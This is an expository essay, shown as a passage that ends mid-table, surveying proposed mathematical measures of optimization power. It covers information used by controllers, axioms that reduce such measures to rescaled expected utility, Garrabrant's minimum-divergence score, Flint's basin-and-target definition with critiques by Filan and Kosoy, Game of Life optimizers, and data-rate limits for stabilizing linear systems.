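No utility defined on the moves alone could express this goal. A mixture's expected utility is a weighted average of its moves' utilities, so the mixture can at best tie with its best move. Mixing helps because opponents adapt to the player's strategy, and the one-step model leaves this out unless the goal distribution includes it.

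### What the observer has to supply

Given a goal, the theorem lets an observer use a policy's performance from the start it actually faced to infer how much information the policy must have used. The inferred amount is at most what the goal requires. For the vault with a 50-bit code, if the goal is an open door, a blind player has a loss of 50 bits and a player who knows the code has a loss of zero, regardless of how much information the vault holds.

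The observer also has to decide what the baseline policy may know. It can use part of the information, such as a weather forecast, and the theorem then applies only to the information the real policy uses beyond that. If the forecast is right 90 per cent of the time, the best policy that sees only the forecast has a loss of 0.47 bits. Someone who always dresses correctly must then use at least 0.47 bits beyond the forecast, compared with 1 bit if the baseline policy sees nothing. The bound for the same person therefore depends on whether the observer takes the forecast for granted.

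Knowing the rules still doesn't count, so the fellow suggests testing for it by taking away an action. A Rubik's cube solver that can no longer turn one face clockwise can turn it anticlockwise three times instead, so if it understands the cube, it should need at most three times as many moves. If it gets stuck on nine cubes out of ten, it didn't understand the cube as well as it seemed to. The algorithm for the best baseline also works with restricted actions, but the test assesses the solver without giving a number of bits.

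The loss is also harsher than most people's idea of failure. Someone who takes an umbrella every day is right as often as someone who tosses a coin, but his loss is infinite because he always fails on dry days. A policy that works in all but one of a million situations but always fails in that one also has an infinite loss, and the theorem then implies nothing about the information it used. An observer who knows which situation that is can avoid this by lowering the goal there.

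Because the goal can be adjusted freely, an observer who picks it after watching the behaviour can always find one that the behaviour meets perfectly. For example, someone who carries an umbrella only on dry days uses 1 bit of information about the weather. Relative to the goal of always being wrongly equipped, his loss is 0 and his blurred version's loss is 1 bit, so by this measure he steers as well as someone who is always rightly equipped. Nothing in the theorem excludes that goal.

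## Can any formula in bits meet all the natural requirements?

An observer who may choose any goal distribution can make almost any behaviour look like good steering. Fixing a utility function in advance removes that freedom, but the number of bits given by the cross-entropy formula then depends on the scale of the utilities. In August 2023 Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, following up *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, looked for a formula that avoids this dependence. They listed the properties a good measure should have and proved that only expected utility expressed in a different unit has them all.

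### The requirements

The measure has three inputs: the default distribution p, the distribution q of outcomes after the system has acted, and the utility function u. S(p, q, u) is the score, and E_q[u] is the expected utility under q. There are six formal requirements.

1. *Continuity.* Small changes in p, q or u change the score only slightly.
2. *Scaling.* S(p, q, αu) = S(p, q, u) for every α > 0.
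3. *Shifting.* S(p, q, u + β) = S(p, q, u) for every β.
4. *Zero for unchanged expected utility.* If E_q[u] = E_p[u], then S(p, q, u) = 0.
5. *Strict monotonicity.* If E_q[u] > E_r[u], then S(p, q, u) > S(p, r, u).
6. *Convex-linearity.* S(p, λq + (1 − λ)r, u) = λS(p, q, u) + (1 − λ)S(p, r, u) for every λ from 0 to 1.

Requirements 4 and 5 together give the score the same sign as the gain in expected utility. S is convex-linear exactly when each outcome has its own score and S is the average of those scores. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted this property because entropy is also an average, taken over the information content of each outcome, −log₂ p(x).

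A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure be "interesting and not weird". An interesting measure would give insights that are hard to get by thinking about utilities directly, so it can't just be expected utility. A weird measure would change when someone adds an imaginary outcome that never happens.

### Back to expected utility

Their Proposition 1 says that the six formal requirements hold only for a rescaled expected utility. In outline, the proof takes three steps.

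1. By convex-linearity, S(p, q, u) = Σ q(x) f(x), where f(x) is the score for reaching x with certainty. The function f may depend on p and u.
2. By strict monotonicity, f ranks all gambles over outcomes in the same order as u. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem on utility implies that two such functions differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so f = c·u + d with c > 0.
3. The default itself must score 0, so d = −c·E_p[u].

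This leaves

S(p, q, u) = c × (E_q[u] − E_p[u]).

The factor c may depend on p and u. Scaling requires it to halve when the utilities double, and continuity requires it to vary smoothly. Conversely, any formula of this kind whose factor does both meets all six requirements. However, the requirements contradict each other unless we exclude constant utility functions. If we keep halving the utilities, scaling holds the score fixed, but in the limit all outcomes are worth the same, so the score has to be 0.

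For a given default and utility function, c is a fixed number, so any formula that meets the six requirements ranks results the same way expected utility does. The score of an outcome can't include a logarithm of how unlikely the result was, except inside c.

The theorem doesn't determine the constant c, which matters when comparing systems that face different problems. One option is to divide the gain in expected utility by the difference between the best and worst utilities. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4, reaching the middle one raises expected utility from 2.33 to 3 and scores 0.67/4 = 0.17. But adding an imaginary outcome worth −1,000 would lower this score to 0.0007, which is weird in the sense above.

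Dividing by the standard deviation of utility under the default avoids this, because outcomes with zero probability under the default don't affect the standard deviation. The division fails if the default is certain, since the standard deviation is then 0. A reply to *mathematical measures of optimization power* suggests something similar, with the average and standard deviation taken over the agent's options. For a lock with 32 codes, someone who knows the code scores √31 ≈ 5.6. If two such locks guard one door, the score rises to √1023 ≈ 32, whereas the ranking measure goes from 5 bits to 10.

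We can also choose c so that reaching the best outcome scores the logarithm of its improbability. In the three-outcome example, the best outcome then scores 1.58 bits and the middle one 0.63. This score is in bits and meets every formal requirement except continuity. If the middle outcome's utility rises from 3 to 4, the best outcome's score stays at 1.58 until the two tie, then drops to 0.58.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel regard the theorem as fairly strong evidence, though not proof, that no interesting measure meets all six requirements. The theorem covers only formulas that depend on p, q and u, so it does not apply to measures that take account of the controller's information or the time the controller needed.

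Theorists don't need a unit of optimizing power if they only want to distinguish stronger optimizers from weaker ones. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats optimizing power as an input, a number k ≥ 0. At k = 0 the distribution over world states is unchanged, and as k grows, the expected value of the target approaches its maximum. Doubling every k would satisfy the same conditions, so k only labels levels of power and has no fixed unit.

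### A gamble that beats a sure thing

The ranking measure takes the logarithm of the default probability of doing at least as well. It meets the scaling, shifting and convex-linearity requirements but fails the other three. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's counterexample uses outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4.

| Result | Expected utility | Average ranking score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 |
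| The default, each outcome a third of the time | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| A coin flip between the worst and the best | 2 | 0.79 |

The scores rank the three results in the reverse of the correct order. The coin flip is worse than doing nothing but gets the highest score. Anyone who agrees with Altair that optimization needs only an ordering can reject requirements 4 and 5, since both refer to expected utility.

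*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix the measure by replacing probabilities with utilities. The score becomes −log₂ of the share of the default's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached, with utility measured from the worst outcome. In the example, the best outcome contributes 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. The middle outcome scores 0 because it and the best outcome together contribute the whole total. The coin flip, at 0.40 bits, still scores higher than the sure thing.

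The essay itself rejects this formula because it is sensitive to imaginary bad outcomes, which the essay says can make the score arbitrarily low. Such outcomes do affect the score, but they raise it. Adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 to the list raises the best outcome's score from 0.81 to 1.58 bits, close to its ordinary ranking score.

### Altair's rate of growth

In *mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), Altair had already tried to base a measure on expected utility, E. He wanted the measure to be positive when E rises and negative when E falls. He also wanted constant optimization power to make E grow exponentially, because optimizers use their gains to make further gains. The rate of change of E alone doesn't give exponential growth, and dividing it by E gives the wrong sign when E is negative. He settled on dividing the rate of change by the absolute value of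 E, although he found the absolute value ad hoc.

For a single step, the corresponding formula is (E_q[u] − E_p[u]) / |E_p[u]|. It fails the shifting requirement. Going from 2.33 to 3 scores 0.29, but if we add 100 to every utility, the same improvement scores 0.007. Altair defended the formula by arguing that utility may have a natural zero, the point at which an optimizer has no resources and can do nothing. That would mean giving up the usual theory, in which choices between gambles don't determine a zero. One reply was that the plain rate of change is good enough, and that growth should be exponential only when optimization power itself is growing.

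### The least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested giving up convex-linearity instead. He starts from a measure of disturbance that ignores goals, such as the KL divergence between the default and some other distribution r. The score is the smallest disturbance that would have done at least as well:

S = min D(p‖r), over all r with E_r[u] ≥ E_q[u].

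In the example, the distribution that reaches an expected utility of 3 with the least disturbance gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Its divergence is 0.14 bits, so reaching the middle outcome with certainty scores 0.14 bits, and any further disturbance is wasted. If expected utility falls, the score is minus the least disturbance needed to get back from the result to something as good as the default. The coin flip then scores −0.02 bits, which puts the scores in the right order.

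This minimum also appears in the theory of multi-armed bandits, which studies how to choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. *Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (2022) defines it as the smallest divergence from a machine's payouts to any distribution with a higher average. It is the average evidence each play provides against the claim that the machine's average is that high. Garrabrant's score therefore measures how quickly observations of the default would refute the claim that the default does as well as the optimizer. *A Finite-Time Analysis of Multi-armed Bandits Problems with Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2011) gives a formula that reduces the search over distributions to a search over one number, and *Dual Representation of Minimum Divergence Under Integral Constraints* (2026) studies the case where each outcome has several numerical values.

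With two outcomes, success and failure, the least disturbance is simply the result itself. Suppose the default is a coin flip.

| Chance of success after acting | Garrabrant's score, D(p‖q) (bits) | Divergence the other way, D(q‖p) (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.92 |
| 99.9% | 3.98 | 0.99 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 |

Certain success gets an infinite score unless the default was already certain to succeed, because a single failure is enough to distinguish the default from something that never fails. A robot that always tidies the room scores infinity whether the room would otherwise have been tidy one time in 2,048 or 2,047 times in 2,048. Certain failure scores only −1 bit here. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel mention a different formula for deliberate harm, the smallest disturbance of the default that does even worse,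 and under that formula the score for certain failure would be infinite.

Adding an outcome that never happens can also bring Garrabrant's score close to zero. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the list includes a third outcome worth 1,000 that never happens. A distribution can now match the expected utility of a 90 per cent success rate by moving about 0.04 per cent of its probability to the third outcome, and the score falls from 0.74 bits to 0.0006. The score for certain success falls from infinity to 0.0007. A bound in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Multi-armed Bandits Problems with Kullback-Leibler Divergences* shows that the problem is general. The score in nats is at most the gain in expected utility divided by the distance between the result and the best outcome on the list. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the proposal "not obviously weird", but it counts as weird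 by their own test.

Minimizing D(r‖p) instead removes both problems. The divergence is infinite if r puts probability on an outcome that is impossible by default, so imaginary outcomes don't matter. Certain success scores −log₂ of its default probability, as in the ranking measure. *On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) uses the underlying fact that restricting a distribution to a set of probability κ gives a divergence of ln(1/κ) nats from the original. But this minimization introduces another failure of continuity, because the score for certainly reaching the best outcome drops suddenly when another outcome ties with it.

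In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) reach nearly this formula from a different starting point. They measure how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a given utility with some degree of competence than by assuming it acts at random. A mouse that runs towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 nats (0.28 bits), and one that always does scores 0.69 nats (1 bit). For a single decision, the score equals the smallest D(r‖p) that gives the same expected utility, where p is a random choice. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19 nats, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative in such cases.

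### The control quantities on the same list

The table leaves aside extreme cases, such as a default or a result that is certain, and points where a formula divides by zero.

| Measure | Continuity | Scaling | Shifting | Zero | Monotonicity | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-ranking bits | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Share of default utility | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
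| Altair's rate, for one step | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Goal-directedness, one decision, no minus sign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gain divided by range of utilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information used | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Entropy reduction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
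| Excess reduction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The three quantities from the control bound meet the scaling and shifting requirements only because they don't involve utility, and for the same reason they must fail monotonicity. If q is better than r under u, then r is better than q under −u, and a quantity that ignores u can't give both rankings. They also fail the zero requirement. Suppose three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 are replaced by a gamble that yields 3 with probability 7/9 and otherwise 0. Expected utility stays at 2.33, but entropy falls by 0.82 bits.

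They also fail linearity. A player who copies a random bit uses 1 bit of information, as does one who enters its opposite, but a player who tosses a coin to choose between these two rules uses none. Likewise, always producing the best of eight equally likely states removes 3 bits of entropy, as does always producing the worst, but tossing a coin to choose between them removes only 2.

Failing linearity hardly counts against them. Entropy itself is not linear, since a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails each have zero entropy, but an even mixture of the two is a fair coin, which has one bit. The analogy with Shannon's theory therefore gives only weak support for requiring linearity. Failing the other two requirements is more serious, because someone with a particular goal has to show separately that the system narrowed the outcomes toward that goal.

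### Is a robbery harder than a job?

One commenter questioned why the zero requirement and strict monotonicity should hold, using the example of someone who wants to maximize income and can either take a menial job or successfully rob a person at gunpoint. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity requires it to score higher, although the robbery seems harder to pull off. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel found this objection reasonable, but replied that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization. They added that a very desirable result may indicate that someone had many options, while a merely difficult result doesn't, because people don't usually aim for difficulty.

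When another commenter asked about alternatives to dropping convex-linearity, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel answered that the zero requirement and strict monotonicity could probably be dropped instead, but that narrowing down the possible formulas would then require an argument about what the measure should capture. Measuring difficulty also requires information that p, q and u don't contain. A reply to Altair's 2012 essay points out that engineers compare optimization methods by number of trials, time, resources and solution quality, and rarely by the size of the target relative to the search space.

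### Adding up

One of Shannon's requirements was that the information in two independent events should equal the sum of the information in each. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel suggest that the most interesting direction for further work is to find similar rules for sequences. For example, the score for going from p₁ to p₃ should equal the score from p₁ to p₂ plus the score from p₂ to p₃.

Together with the six requirements, this rule forces c to be the same for every default. That excludes dividing by the default's standard deviation, but dividing by the range of utilities still works. Garrabrant's score breaks the rule. Raising the chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent scores 0.74 bits in one step, but only 0.21 + 0.13 = 0.34 bits by way of 75 per cent, and the total shrinks towards 0 as the steps get smaller. A system that improves things smoothly would therefore score almost nothing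 if someone measured it moment by moment.

If scores add across separate tasks, a machine becomes more powerful by repeating itself, which seems odd. A commenter gives the example of a machine that earns 3 ranking bits for solving a puzzle with eight positions and 6 for solving two such puzzles. The commenter proposes calling the total "optimization pressure" and reserving "power" for the average over possible runs.

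Measures based on utility can't add across tasks. Suppose a system raises the chance of success in one task and lowers it in an unrelated one, and overall utility is the sum of the two tasks' utilities. If the first task is worth a hundred times as much as the second, expected utility rises, so the overall score must be positive. If the values are reversed, expected utility falls, so the overall score must be negative. But by the scaling requirement, each task's score is the same in both cases, so their sum is too. The argument uses only scaling, the zero requirement and monotonicity, so giving up convex-linearity, as Garrabrant does, doesn't help.

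## What do definitions based on robustness measure?

The measures in the last section all need a utility function, and most also need a default distribution. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) uses neither. Flint calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move from any state in one set, the basin of attraction, to a smaller set, the target set, even when something disturbs it on the way. The system has to include everything that takes part, so a house under construction counts only together with its builders, their food and the blueprint. If someone removes a wall during the night, the builders put it back the next day.

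Flint also describes a short program that calculates √2. It starts with the guess x = 1 and repeatedly moves x a small step down the slope of (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² = 2. If someone uses a debugger to overwrite x while the program is running, the program still arrives at √2. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like this.

The basin is smaller than Flint says, though. He writes that the first guess can be any number, but (x² − 2)² is just as low at −√2 as at √2, and overwriting x with −1 sends the program to −√2. With his step size of 0.001, a guess of 100 makes the program overshoot further with each step until it crashes. Any guess between 0 and about 15.9 leads to √2.

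### What Flint would compare

Flint proposes comparing optimizing systems by their robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance they tolerate and how large the disturbances can be. He also asks how clearly one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on, which he calls duality. This separation is easy for a robot moving a vase but not for a tree. Finally, he asks whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target, which he calls retargetability. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no microscopic change makes a ball roll to a different place in its valley. To make a tree grow leaves of a different shape, one would have to change the DNA in all its cells.

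Flint gives no formula for any of these, and robustness is hard to quantify. For example, the robot can lift a ball over a barrier that would stop the ball alone, but if someone flips the sign of one calculation in its code, it may carry the ball to the top. So neither system tolerates everything that the other does. A commenter pointed out that a tiny change, such as flicking an off switch, can stop an optimizer completely. He concluded that one must already know which part is optimizing to measure the size of a disturbance usefully.

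### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, objected to definitions that compare what happens with what would happen if a thing were absent. Suppose a capped bottle holds half a litre of water in a room of 50 cubic metres. Without the cap, the water would evaporate, and each molecule would have about 100,000 times as much space. The cap therefore keeps the entropy of each molecule's position log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits lower, but few people would call it an optimizer.

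The capped bottle isn't an optimizing system by Flint's definition. The water starts inside and stays inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If someone moves a molecule out of the bottle, the cap doesn't bring it back.

A reader's colleague at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory replied that the result depends on Flint's choice of basin. She imagined a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. If the basin includes only the states with all the water inside, this bottle fails the test just as the ordinary one does. If it includes states with water anywhere in the room, the one-way cap passes, with 16.6 bits per molecule, and the ordinary cap still fails. The basin should therefore include every state from which the system reaches the target. (A one-way cap that needed no energy would be a Maxwell's demon and would break the second law.)

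Filan's other example is his liver. Without it he would earn nothing, so comparing outcomes with and without it suggests that the liver optimizes his bank balance. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking which part does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan replies that he considers the liver an optimizer, since it reliably performs its tasks in the body, but not an optimizer of his income. Flint's definition can express this if the body is treated as a system with its own target set, but the observer has to choose which system to study.

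Whether something counts as an optimizing system also depends on the choice of target. Flint says a satellite isn't an optimizing system, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push. The colleague noted that drag eventually brings many satellites down, so relative to the target "wreckage on the ground", such a satellite behaves like a ball in a valley.

### Basin and target in bits

In reply to a comment, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by the size of the target set relative to the basin. If the basin has B states and the target set has T, we can write this as

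log₂(B/T).

For continuous states, B and T are volumes. The √2 program stops when the slope is below 10⁻⁸, which puts x within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of √2. If the basin includes only guesses between 0 and 15.9, the ratio is about 34 bits.

The ratio is related to entropy reduction by

ΔH = log₂(B/T) + [log₂ T − H(Y)] − [log₂ B − H(X)].

If the system is equally likely to start anywhere in the basin and equally likely to end anywhere in the target set, both brackets are zero and ΔH equals the log ratio. The log ratio has the advantage that, unlike ΔH, it doesn't depend on the starting probabilities. For the computer that always prints 00000, it is 5 bits even when only eight strings are possible at the start. The log ratio also equals the outcome-ranking bits for reaching the target if all the states in the basin have equal weight and the target states tie for best.

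Neither quantity measures whether a system recovers from a disturbance. Suppose a repeating machine sets a 5-bit string to 00000 every second. A one-shot machine does this once, switches on a "done" flag and never acts again. The repeating machine has a ratio of 5 bits. The one-shot machine has 64 states, counting the flag. Its target is the string 00000 with the flag on, and it gets there from the 32 states with the flag off and from the target itself, so its ratio is log₂ 33 = 5.04 bits. If someone flips a digit after both machines have set the string, the repeating machine corrects it within a second, while the one-shot machine never does, despite its slightly higher ratio.

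The ratio also doesn't show whether a system can be retargeted. Suppose a machine has a dial with 32 settings and keeps turning the string into whatever the dial shows. Its ratio is 5 bits at each setting, the same as the repeating machine's. But its owner can choose among 32 results, so in Wentworth's sense the dial has a capacity of 5 bits, while the repeating machine has none.

### How many bits does it take to hold something steady?

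If robustness required information, we could still use the information a controller needs as a measure of it. Control theorists have studied this for linear systems, in which a state X follows the rule

next X = aX + noise − control.

Without control, any distance from 0 grows by the factor a at each step. At each step, the controller receives one of M messages about the state, which carries at most log₂ M bits.

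The control bound gives a minimum for the information a controller needs. Blind shifts leave the differential entropy unchanged, while multiplying the state by a raises it by log₂ a. The blind baseline is therefore −log₂ a, and a controller that keeps the entropy from rising needs at least log₂ a bits per step. The minimum is 1 bit for a state that doubles each step, while for a state that halves, the baseline is +1 bit and the controller needs no information.

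By the data-rate theorem, log₂ a is also the threshold for stability. Nair and Evans (2005) showed in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* that any average rate above log₂ a is enough for systems with random noise. If the number of possible messages must be the same at every step, the smallest number that works is ⌊a⌋ + 1, as Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*. A state that doubles at each step therefore needs three possible messages, or about 1.58 bits per step.

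Suppose the noise is never larger than 1 and the controller knows that X is between −C and C. It divides this range into M equal parts, learns which part contains X, and subtracts a times that part's midpoint. The next state is then within (a/M)·C + 1 of 0. Repeating this brings the bound on the state's distance from 0 toward 1/(1 − a/M), provided a is smaller than M.

| Growth factor per step, a | Messages, M | Bits per step | State stays within |
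|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | No limit |
| 2 | 3 | 1.58 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 10 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

Three of these systems stay within 2 of the target, and their controllers receive 0, 2 and 4 bits per step. Most of the difference in bits comes from how unstable each system is. Only the bits beyond log₂ a keep the state closer to the target, and they soon stop helping much, because the noise alone can push the state 1 away. A rate of 4 bits per step therefore isn't enough to tell whether a controller is holding a very unstable system loosely or a more stable one tightly.

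According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), the theorem for a state with several components adds up log₂ of the growth factor over the growing directions only. The paper credits more general versions to Tatikonda and Mitter, among others. If one component doubles while another halves, the total entropy stays constant, so the control bound for the pair requires no information. But the doubling component grows without limit unless the controller gets more than 1 bit per step.

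Two controllers that receive the same number of bits can also differ in robustness. When a = 1.5, a controller that learns only the sign of X and always shifts the state by 3 in the opposite direction keeps the state within 4, according to the table. But if a push moves the state to 10, the next positions are 12, 15 and 19.5 even without noise, and the controller never recovers.

Kostina and colleagues found a one-bit scheme that does recover. The bit usually gives the sign, but at regular intervals it shows whether the state is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops acting and tests larger and larger ranges until it finds the state. They proved that this keeps the average size of the state bounded even when the noise is unbounded, as long as very large disturbances are rare enough. The scheme still uses one bit per step, so the extra robustness comes from using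 the same number of bits better and from the controller's memory.

For linear systems, the same formula covers staying near a point, staying within a set and recovering from anywhere. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* stresses that for nonlinear systems these are fundamentally different problems.

### Eaters and gliders

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to define Flint's quantities exactly in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). John Conway's Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells that are alive or dead. A live cell survives a step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The rules don't mark any part of the grid as an agent, so Krakovna and Kumar define an agent as a pattern of live cells that someone can place in different surroundings.

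A pattern is robust for a set of target boards, within a set of surroundings, if placing it in any of those surroundings leads the game to one of the targets. The basin of attraction is the largest set of surroundings for which this holds. A disturbance is part of the surroundings, such as a pattern that will collide with the agent fifty steps later.

Their examples match Flint's. A block, a square of four live cells that never changes, corresponds to the bottle cap. A glider travels across the grid, and a collision can send it off course permanently, so it corresponds to the satellite. An eater destroys gliders that hit it and then returns to its original shape, so it corresponds to the ball in a valley.

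For retargetability, Krakovna and Kumar ask whether a small change to the pattern gives it a different target. Rotating a glider gun, which fires gliders repeatedly, makes it fire into a different quarter of the board. Changing the input to a computer built out of Life cells can change its output. They suspect that retargetability conflicts with robustness, because anything in the surroundings that alters the input also changes the target. Likewise, anyone who bumps the dial of the machine with the dial changes its result.

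Krakovna and Kumar leave open how to measure the size of a set of boards. Counting the boards doesn't work well, because there are infinitely many with a glider heading for an eater and only one with the eater alone, which makes the log ratio infinite. They also suggest using the number of live cells, the size of the smallest rectangle around them, or the length of the shortest program that describes the set.

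They had to withdraw one example, the empty board, which they had counted as an optimizing system because small groups of cells on it die out. Such groups also die out in the empty areas around any finite pattern, which would make every finite pattern an optimizing system. A commenter suggested treating parts of the board that can't affect each other as separate systems. That would keep the dying cells from counting towards a distant block, but it would still require deciding when two parts are separate.

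### Freezing the thermostat

J. Bostock proposed a measure that tests the response to a push directly. It applies to a network of variables in which some influence others, such as the temperatures of a room and the settings of a thermostat over time. Let p be an earlier variable, f a later one, and A the part that might be optimizing. The measure compares how much f changes after a tiny change in p when A can react and when A is frozen, meaning that it does exactly what it did before the change:

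Op = −log₂ [(df/dp with A reacting) / (df/dp with A frozen)].

In Bostock's example, a thermostat lowers the room's temperature at each step by 1 per cent of how far it measured the room to be above the 25-degree target one step earlier. If the room starts slightly warmer, the whole difference remains after 1,000 steps with the thermostat frozen, but the example's formulas give a difference about 25,000 times smaller with it running, so Op is 14.6 bits. A thermostat twice as strong scores 29.7 bits. Adding a large regular swing in temperature doesn't change the score.

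Bostock also tried the measure on the Lorenz system, three equations from a simplified model of convection. With one of the three variables as A, the score was negative, meaning that A's reactions made the effect of the push larger than it would have been with A frozen.

Op has some advantages over the log ratio. It needs no probabilities or target set, only one course of events and the rules that produced it. It also accounts for how hard the system is to control. Suppose a controller shrinks a push to a tenth of its size in one step. If the state would otherwise have doubled, Op is log₂(2/0.1) = 4.3 bits, and if it would have halved, Op is 2.3 bits.

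Like the information used, Op is zero for a blind policy, because nothing in A reacts. But it is also zero for the controller that learns only the sign of the state, even though that controller keeps an unstable state within bounds. An infinitesimal push doesn't change the sign, so the controller acts as it would if it were frozen. A push of finite size would detect the controller, but the score would then depend on the size chosen. A controller that cancels pushes completely has an infinite Op. Someone must also choose which part of the network is A, the same difficulty that arose when the bowl could count as a controller.

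### Is this more than an attractor?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, argued in a review of Flint's essay that his definition is the standard notion of an attractor in dynamical systems theory, a connection that *The ground of optimization* acknowledges. Kosoy also argued that the phrase "despite perturbations" is redundant, because a system that remains in the basin after a perturbation will still go to the target.

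She is right if the basin covers every variable that matters. When someone flips a digit of the one-shot machine's finished string, the flag is still on, and the resulting state is outside the basin. But an observer who overlooks the flag would put all 32 strings in the basin. Checking the phrase about disturbances would show him that his description is incomplete, so the phrase is a useful test even if it adds nothing to the mathematics.

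Kosoy mainly objects that Flint's definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. She writes that if we ignore this, the risks from optimization would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions from AI risk. Flint says that agents are a narrower class than optimizing systems, but Kosoy replies that he doesn't explain the difference.

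To fill this gap, a commenter suggested that an object solves a task if adding it to an environment makes the whole an optimizing system for that task's target. The object is more general the more tasks it solves, the more varied they are, and the faster and more robustly it solves them. Flint liked the idea but noted that someone must also tell the object which target to pursue in each case. The proposal would distinguish a ball from a capable robot, but someone would still have to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts.

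Kosoy also prefers a utility function to a target set, because a target set only distinguishes reaching the target from missing it. Another commenter gave the example of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible and so has no final state to aim for. Flint worried that if any ordering of states were allowed, some ordering would make any given system count as an optimizer. He came to think that an ordering could work if someone found a measure of how tightly the system's path is constrained, but he didn't have such a measure.

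### Does optimization need time?

Wentworth objects that Flint's definition requires a system to change over time. A program can find the minimum of a function by deriving a formula for its slope and solving for the point where the slope is zero. This seems to be optimization, but the program never improves a guess. If someone overwrites a number halfway through, the answer will probably be wrong. Flint doesn't see needing time as an obvious fault. Wentworth answered that the problem "find the x that makes f(x) smallest" doesn't involve time, so it would be surprising if the definition had to.

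The √2 program and the formula solve the same problem and give the same answer to about nine digits, so a measure of results should score them equally. Flint's definition separates them because only the program recovers from errors made during the computation. If a person checks the formula's answer and reruns the formula when the answer is wrong, the person and the formula together also recover from errors, but the person supplies the robustness.

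Wentworth also pointed out that a system may iterate only on part of its problem. Someone solving a quadratic equation may use the √2 program to find the square root and then put the result into a formula. The target set of the repeated steps is the correct square root, but the person wants the solution to the equation.

### Does drifting towards high entropy count?

The universe as a whole moves towards maximum entropy from almost any starting state. Flint argues that this makes it at most an extremely weak optimizing system, because nearly all possible states are already close to maximum entropy. For example, if 100 gas molecules can each be in the left or right half of a box, 99.8 per cent of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements have between 35 and 65 molecules on the left. Going from all arrangements to these is a reduction of only 0.003 bits. The colleague from the Applied Physics Laboratory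 argued instead that a system that brings nearly everything into its target is a strong optimizer. By the log ratio, Flint is right, because a target that covers almost the whole basin requires almost no narrowing.

Closed systems cause more trouble for the definition. In classical mechanics, if one tracks every particle, the volume of the set of possible states never changes, so a closed system can't move from a large basin to a smaller target set. A commenter gave the example of a mushroom growing in a sealed chamber, where the atoms can be arranged in far more ways once the mushroom has grown and given off heat than when there were only spores and soil.

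Flint expects that any sealed system will eventually run down, and suggests either assuming an outside source of power or setting a time limit. *Defining optimization* similarly proposes that optimization may be temporary in systems that eventually spread out over all their possible states. A time limit doesn't help with the mushroom, since the volume stays the same from the start. The target set is small only if the description leaves out the heat, just as Yudkowsky's person leaves out the photon.

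Another commenter asked about a metal bar that is hotter at one end. The bar's temperature evens out on its own, and does so again after someone heats one end. Suppose we describe the bar by the temperatures of ten segments, each recorded as one of 100 whole degrees. Of the 100¹⁰ possible descriptions, only 100 have the same temperature throughout, so the ratio is about 60 bits. If we instead list every way of distributing the bar's energy among its atoms, almost all of them already give an even temperature, so the ratio is close to 0 bits.

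## Would two observers get the same number?

Both descriptions of the metal bar are correct, although one gives about 60 bits and the other about 0. Anyone who calculates a measure of optimization makes at least four such choices: which variables to track, which coordinates to record them in, where the controller ends and the controlled system begins, and how probable the possible states are. Two careful observers can choose differently without either making a mistake.

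### Which variables?

Take again the swap between Yudkowsky's random switch and a waste bit that is certainly 1. Three observers record different parts of this system.

| Variables tracked | Entropy before (bits) | Entropy after (bits) | Entropy reduction (bits) | Blind baseline (bits) | Excess (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
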